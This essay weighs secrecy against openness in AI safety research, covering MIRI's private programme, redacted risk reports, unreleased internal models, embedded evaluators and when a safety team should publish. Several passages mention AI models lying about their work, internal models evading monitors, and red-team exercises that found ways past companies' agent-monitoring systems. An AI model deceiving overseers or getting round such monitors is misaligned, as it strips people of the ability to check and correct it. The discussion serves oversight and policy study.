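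Soares also hoped that privacy would save time by letting MIRI's staff concentrate on new research instead of explaining half-formed ideas to people who would probably get little from them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could wait for the equations. But Maxwell found them by reading Faraday's work, so the example also shows that an outsider can make discoveries from someone else's unfinished ideas. Soares's other precedents, solitary scientists and stealth start-ups, suffer from survivorship bias.

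MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, and get criticism from visitors and outside scientists, and other people might waste time rediscovering MIRI's results. Soares still predicted that it would significantly speed up research overall. He thought researchers would have to clear up some confusions before they could tackle others. When a discovery takes several steps in order, groups that share each step finish sooner. The advantage of sharing is small if hardly anyone else is working on the same steps, which was roughly how Soares saw MIRI's position.

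### Why the programme failed

In late 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong, and he did not list secrecy as a possible cause.

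Secrecy could have made any of those problems worse. An outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory, or suggested a better way to test it, before MIRI had worked on the project for three years. But open research had not solved alignment either. MIRI had published its earlier work on the foundations of alignment, and in 2020 its leaders were also pessimistic about most of other groups' proposals. The difficulty of alignment is enough to explain the failure, although MIRI's leaders judged both their own work and everyone else's.

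The team was also small. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) records three additional research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and predicts a total of six to eight hires by the end of 2019. A group of that size can pursue only a few approaches at once. But its size may have been partly a result of its secrecy, because MIRI had warned that the policy would make recruitment harder.

MIRI's public research isn't a fair comparison for its private research. In 2020 its staff published several pieces of theory, including infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. But MIRI cautioned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so the public and private work probably differed in more than secrecy.

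Soares described the abandoned project only in outline, as an attempt to find a practical foundation for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Someone planning a similar project could learn from his post that MIRI's project had gone badly, but not which ideas had failed or why. If the theory was flawed, that person might spend another three years discovering the same flaw.

Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or moved on to new experiments. In 2024, MIRI described several years of reorientation after the programme ended. The private programme may have widened the range of ideas its researchers considered, but it did not produce the breakthrough they wanted, and it left outsiders little to build on.

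### What the large companies publish

Large AI companies have more to keep secret than MIRI did, including products, training methods and models. They still publish a good deal about safety, including research papers, test results for new models and risk assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding some safety information. The information could help malicious people, or it could be commercially sensitive, as details of training and computing power are. Companies may therefore publish a conclusion about safety without much of the evidence for it.

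The August report had a public and a private version. One subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

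METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version couldn't have seen how close the judgment was.

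Outsiders can sometimes find weaknesses in the evidence a company does present. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample and question wording made the results weak evidence about risk.

Companies also seem to have tightened their rules on publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look hostile, though a person close to DeepMind said it did not block papers on security weaknesses. These accounts come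 from unnamed people, and the rules covered AI research in general. But a six-month delay would probably harm safety research more than most sciences, since developers may have replaced the model by the time outsiders can read about its faults.

### Stronger models inside than outside

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it regularly trained exploratory versions that it did not intend to release.

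On 24 November, Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI told her it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

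METR measured the difference on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. With the newest internal models included, the estimated rate of progress rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that one model, Mythos, was a sudden jump and the underlying rate had not changed, but that the internal models make this hard to defend.

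Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's chart to compare the best internal model with the best public model on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the gap may have been larger if a smaller team had access earlier.

Outsiders are likely to fall further behind if AI progress speeds up. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for more than four months. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month delay leaves outsiders as far behind as an eight-month delay did before. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also expects delays to get longer. A company that releases a model has to build safeguards against misuse, prepare its computer systems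 and deal with legal questions. This takes staff away from developing the next model, so a company in a race may put off the release.

Outside safety researchers can usually study only public models. If hidden reasoning first appears in an internal model, they may not be able to observe it for months, and by then the company may already be using a stronger model to build the next one. A monitoring method that works on a public model may also fail on an internal one that is better at avoiding detection. Outsiders can still find problems that public and internal models share, but they can't easily tell which problems are shared.

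Here the subject itself is secret, whereas in most of the natural experiments outsiders lacked a result but could usually do their own research on the same subject. The closest parallel is the case of the engineered mice, where easier access to the mice brought in new researchers and new lines of work.

### Letting a few outsiders in

Companies can give selected outsiders access to a model without releasing it to everyone. An outside laboratory might, for example, want to study the effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates different answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score from a grader. A model trained this way might learn to do the task well, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

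To tell these possibilities apart, the laboratory could teach the model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then see which it does. The laboratory would have to repeat the test on versions from different stages of training to find out whether the model increasingly does what the grader rewards.

The public version alone couldn't answer the question because it shows only the end of training. The laboratory could do the study if the company shared the earlier versions, but other researchers couldn't repeat it without the same access.

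Evaluators who work inside a company can see its internal records as well as its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with their combined time equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

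Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would have access similar to that of employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

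| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | Limits on what they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| METR's six researchers at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in set categories, such as customer data and model designs |
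| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |

METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check how METR interpreted the hidden evidence, much of which METR considered open to several interpretations.

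Companies had removed less from earlier reviews. The material OpenAI removed from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. Sato, who works at METR, said the removals did not affect the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. More may have been removed from the November study because it examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which a rival would like to know. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are becoming more secretive.

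Evaluators also have to keep secrets from one another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies but leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake in an evaluation.

Even so, small numbers of outsiders have found problems quickly. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which people tried to get past the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and someone from the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and also found new ones. The exercises show that the companies could get useful criticism without revealing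 their systems to the public. They don't show how much an outside perspective helped, because the companies' own staff might have found the same flaws given the same time.

None of this work yet measures the speed of discovery in AI safety. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. But it thought AI itself caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%, and it did not compare open and closed research. To measure how secrecy affects the speed of safety research, somebody would need to know when a company's staff first found a problem or a solution, and when outsiders found the same thing. The dates on GCHQ's papers made that comparison possible for cryptography, but only after more than 20 years.

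## What an AI lab's safety team could keep private, and for how long

Safety teams have to decide now what to publish and who should see it first. They can't wait 20 years for a comparison like the one from GCHQ, so they have to use arguments and evidence from other fields.

### Findings that also make AI more capable

Knowing why a model makes mistakes can often help someone build a stronger one. Nate Soares, who announced MIRI's private research programme, raised this problem in *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but expected that any interpretability research good enough to make AI much safer would first produce serious gains in capability. He wanted researchers to stop publishing at that point and share their insights only within a network of people from several organisations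 who had promised not to use them to build stronger AI.

Soares admitted that this would slow research. He also guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. One reader replied that interpretability might depend less on a few big insights than on software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and complain. This reader would have accepted speeding up AI progress by six months in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

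*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why faster progress for everyone could be dangerous. In his example, an AI needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a nine-month lead could do that work and stay ahead, but if published research had cut its lead to three months, a less careful rival could overtake it. Bostrom nevertheless thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much about other things. Deciding whether to publish a safety technique is harder when it would reveal too much.

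Daniel Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race to build AGI, meaning AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task. He explained in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that he had changed his mind because he now thought rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that China's government would find out about a secret American project anyway. This is a better argument for announcing what a model can do than for publishing how to build it, because even a rival that is already racing as hard as it can could use a good method.

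Fear of helping rivals can also stop safety researchers from talking to each other. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* quotes an insider on MIRI's reasons for secrecy. Staff worried that their way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. The insider thought the staff had been "overly cautious" and had too little evidence for this fear.

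### Room for bad news and different ideas

If everyone will see the results, a company may avoid research that could embarrass it. The AI Futures Project concedes this in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), though it recommends making nearly all AI research public. Companies might run fewer tests for AI misbehaviour and do more "safety theater", which looks responsible but teaches them little. MIRI's researchers likewise said they thought more freely in private.

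A company that sees a result before deciding whether to publish it can hide a bad one. A safety team could instead set the publication date before it runs the test. The team would then have time to check the result and fix any fault, but could not keep the result secret just because it looked bad.

Privacy might also keep research varied. Bostrom pointed out that open development makes it easier for companies to use the same code and methods, so their AIs might all have the same flaw. But secrecy doesn't guarantee variety, as the two similar proofs of VP ≠ VNP suggest. A research director can also assign different methods to different teams and still let them publish.

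### Errors that insiders miss

Bostrom thought people could fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. If so, outside criticism should help safety research more than it helps the rest of AI development. He added that the argument might not hold for an unusually careful and public-spirited group, because outsiders could weaken its focus on safety.

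In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes a study of the risks at four AI companies by METR, where she works. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the answers. When a wider range of colleagues saw them, they raised "a whole host of new considerations". Cotra does not say whether these changed METR's conclusions, but this is direct evidence from safety research that a small, informed group can overlook things.

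Kokotajlo feared that only a few dozen people would judge whether a secret AGI was trustworthy. He proposed that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe their systems are safe. They would keep secret the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He guessed that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, though progress would not necessarily speed up in proportion.

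The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan proposes a deal between the United States and China to develop AI slowly. Under the deal, anyone could read almost all the research at leading companies, or buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models. The plan compares this with two more secretive arrangements and gives rough guesses of how much progress in AI algorithms would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share of progress that leaks |
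|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, except for weights, much of the training data and a few other secrets | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site, who can go home; outsiders get edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |

The planners say they are not security experts, but if their estimates are roughly right, publishing nearly everything would leak only 20 percentage points more than a secure site whose staff go home, because researchers at such a site can still remember an algorithm when they leave. Secrecy may protect ordinary companies even less, since their staff can leave for a rival.

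The plan's advocates also expect openness to make dangerous research less attractive. A company has less reason to develop AI that reasons in a form people can't read if every rival immediately gets the same advantage. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* replied that being first would still be worth something. The commenter also worried that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Anyone can download these models, and nobody can recall them once they are released.

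Cotra liked the proposal but thought it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expected a more limited system based on outside auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the narrower request that evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists could judge it for themselves and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which often leave out the details a rival would need to copy a method.

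Even this narrower demand conflicts with commercial secrecy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets.

### Telling rivals in private

Trusted outside experts, including some at rival companies, could criticise a result without making it public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to look for blind spots in their own evaluations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. But Cotra writes that people have tried sharing evidence privately between companies and found it very difficult.

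One obstacle may be antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that company lawyers can't easily let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere. It supports a bill introduced in July 2026 that would protect cooperation on certain serious AI risks. The article's two authors had helped develop the idea for the bill. Companies would have to limit their use of what they learned for other purposes, much as members of Soares's proposed network would promise to do. OpenAI seems less worried about the law. Its policy chief said in September that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

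### One team with three results

Suppose a safety team at an AI company wants to detect when a model lies about its work. In one year it has three results:

- **A rough idea.** One researcher suspects that a lying model will write longer reasoning when someone asks an unexpected follow-up question. Nobody has tested this.
- **A failed method.** The team spent four months training a second model to catch lies. It did well in tests but missed most of the lies told by a newer model.
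- **A finding that raises capability.** A change to training makes models lie less, but also lets them complete much longer programming tasks.

The team could keep each result secret permanently, release it later, show it to a trusted circle or publish it immediately.

| | Permanent secrecy | Delayed release | Trusted circle | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough idea | Few people can test it | Leaves time for a first test | Brings early criticism | Lets anyone test it, but may attract people to a bad guess |
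| Failed method | Others repeat the failure | Leaves time to fix a weakness | Helps with the fix | Saves others the most time |
| Finding that raises capability | Other companies' models go on lying | Leaves time to prepare safeguards | Spreads the safety benefit to a few companies | Spreads the safety benefit and the new ability to everyone |

### The rough idea

The team should probably share an untested guess with its colleagues and a few outsiders straight away, then publish after a first test. Geneticists who had shared results before publication reported new collaborations more often than being scooped, but this may not hold for guesses that haven't been tested.

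The route-finding experiment supports a short delay before sharing, because intermittent contact kept people's routes more varied than constant contact did. But those people received exact scores, whereas a safety team might wait months and still not know whether its idea was any good. A delay would keep other teams from copying this one, but this team could still copy them.

The Polymath Project is the best precedent for publishing a rough idea immediately, but its participants could check each other's mathematics by reading it. Testing this idea requires a model that the team knows is lying.

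A safety team has little reason to keep a rough idea secret permanently. Doing so would leave few people to turn the idea into a working method, as happened with Ellis's idea at GCHQ. Secrecy would also give the lab little protection, because rivals have plenty of rough ideas of their own and don't know which ones will work. Six months would be a reasonable limit on delaying publication, although no study provides an exact figure.

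### The failed method

Suppose three other companies each have a 50% chance of spending four months on the same method. Publishing would save them an average of six months of work in total (3 × 0.5 × 4) and would take the team perhaps two weeks of writing. It might also stop one of them from relying on a lie detector that doesn't work.

When American patent applications became public sooner, inventors seem to have duplicated each other's work less. This supports immediate publication, but patents describe inventions that work and give their owners legal protection. The survey of null results is closer to a safety team's situation. Most respondents remembered using someone else's null result, though their memories are weaker evidence than the patent comparison.

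The team should publish its data and test conditions along with its conclusion. Researchers who read only that one lie detector had failed might give up on all lie detectors too soon, like the medical researchers in Zollman's model.

A short delay makes sense if the failure shows people how to get past a lie detector that a company is already using. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) describes how computer security researchers usually tell a program's developers about a serious flaw before announcing it, to give them time to fix it. The comparison is imperfect because developers can usually fix a program, but there may be no known way to fix the lie detector. The team could tell the affected companies at once and publish after three months, even if nobody had found a fix.

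Permanent secrecy, or an account as general as MIRI's, would make rivals waste time. That might help the company commercially, but it would not make anyone's AI safer.

### The finding that raises capability

The case for secrecy is strongest for the third result, the new training method. If AI companies reused it as readily as the open group in the genomics contest reused code, they would all soon have stronger models. But using the method may require enormous computing power, which the contest's entrants did not need to reuse each other's code.

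In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' study of patent secrecy orders, those lasting more than three years reduced follow-on work, while those lasting less than a year made no measurable difference. But in AI, where companies may replace a model within months, a one-year delay could do much more harm. Economists studying patent secrecy also treated lost follow-on work as a harm, whereas a safety team might want to prevent some of it. Their results suggest that secrecy can slow other people's work, but they don't show whether a safety team should use it to do so.

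The team could start by showing the method to safety researchers at a few other companies, who could check that it reduces lying. Wartime contractors could share secrets with trusted firms, and secrecy orders did no clear harm to follow-on work among them. But those contractors all worked for the same government, while AI companies compete for customers. It would also be hard to check whether the companies kept their promises not to use the method to build stronger AI.

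The team could publish its evidence that a method reduces lying but withhold the details. Rivals would still learn that such a method exists, which might be enough to start them looking for it.

A safety team probably couldn't keep a method secret permanently. The Seitz report advised officials not to count on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified in 2026 that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, as Just Security reports. A rival can match a model's abilities without discovering the same method, so the method might stay secret for longer. But without the method, other companies' models would keep lying more than they would with it, just as secrecy about differential cryptanalysis left other designers with weaker encryption.

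The team should review its decision about every three months, and publish the method once rivals have similar abilities or good safeguards exist. If the method turns out to reduce lying a lot but add little capability, the team should publish it immediately.

### Walls between teams inside the company

A company can keep a result from the public and still share it with its own staff, much as Los Alamos did. Restricting what staff can tell each other reduces the number of people who can leak a secret, but it also makes it harder for colleagues to find the cause of a failure, as it did at Theranos.

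All the company's safety researchers should be able to read about the rough idea and the failed method. Only people who need the details of the new training method should have them, but everyone who judges a model's safety should know what the method does and that the model's developers used it. Otherwise they might credit the model's better behaviour to something else, or miss a new risk.

Temporary secrecy between two teams could help when they are looking for different ways to detect lies. They could work separately for a month, then share all their results, including the worst, since even the best performers in the route-finding experiment learned from worse routes. A month is far longer than the gaps between sharing in that experiment, so the company should shorten it if the teams keep making the same mistakes.
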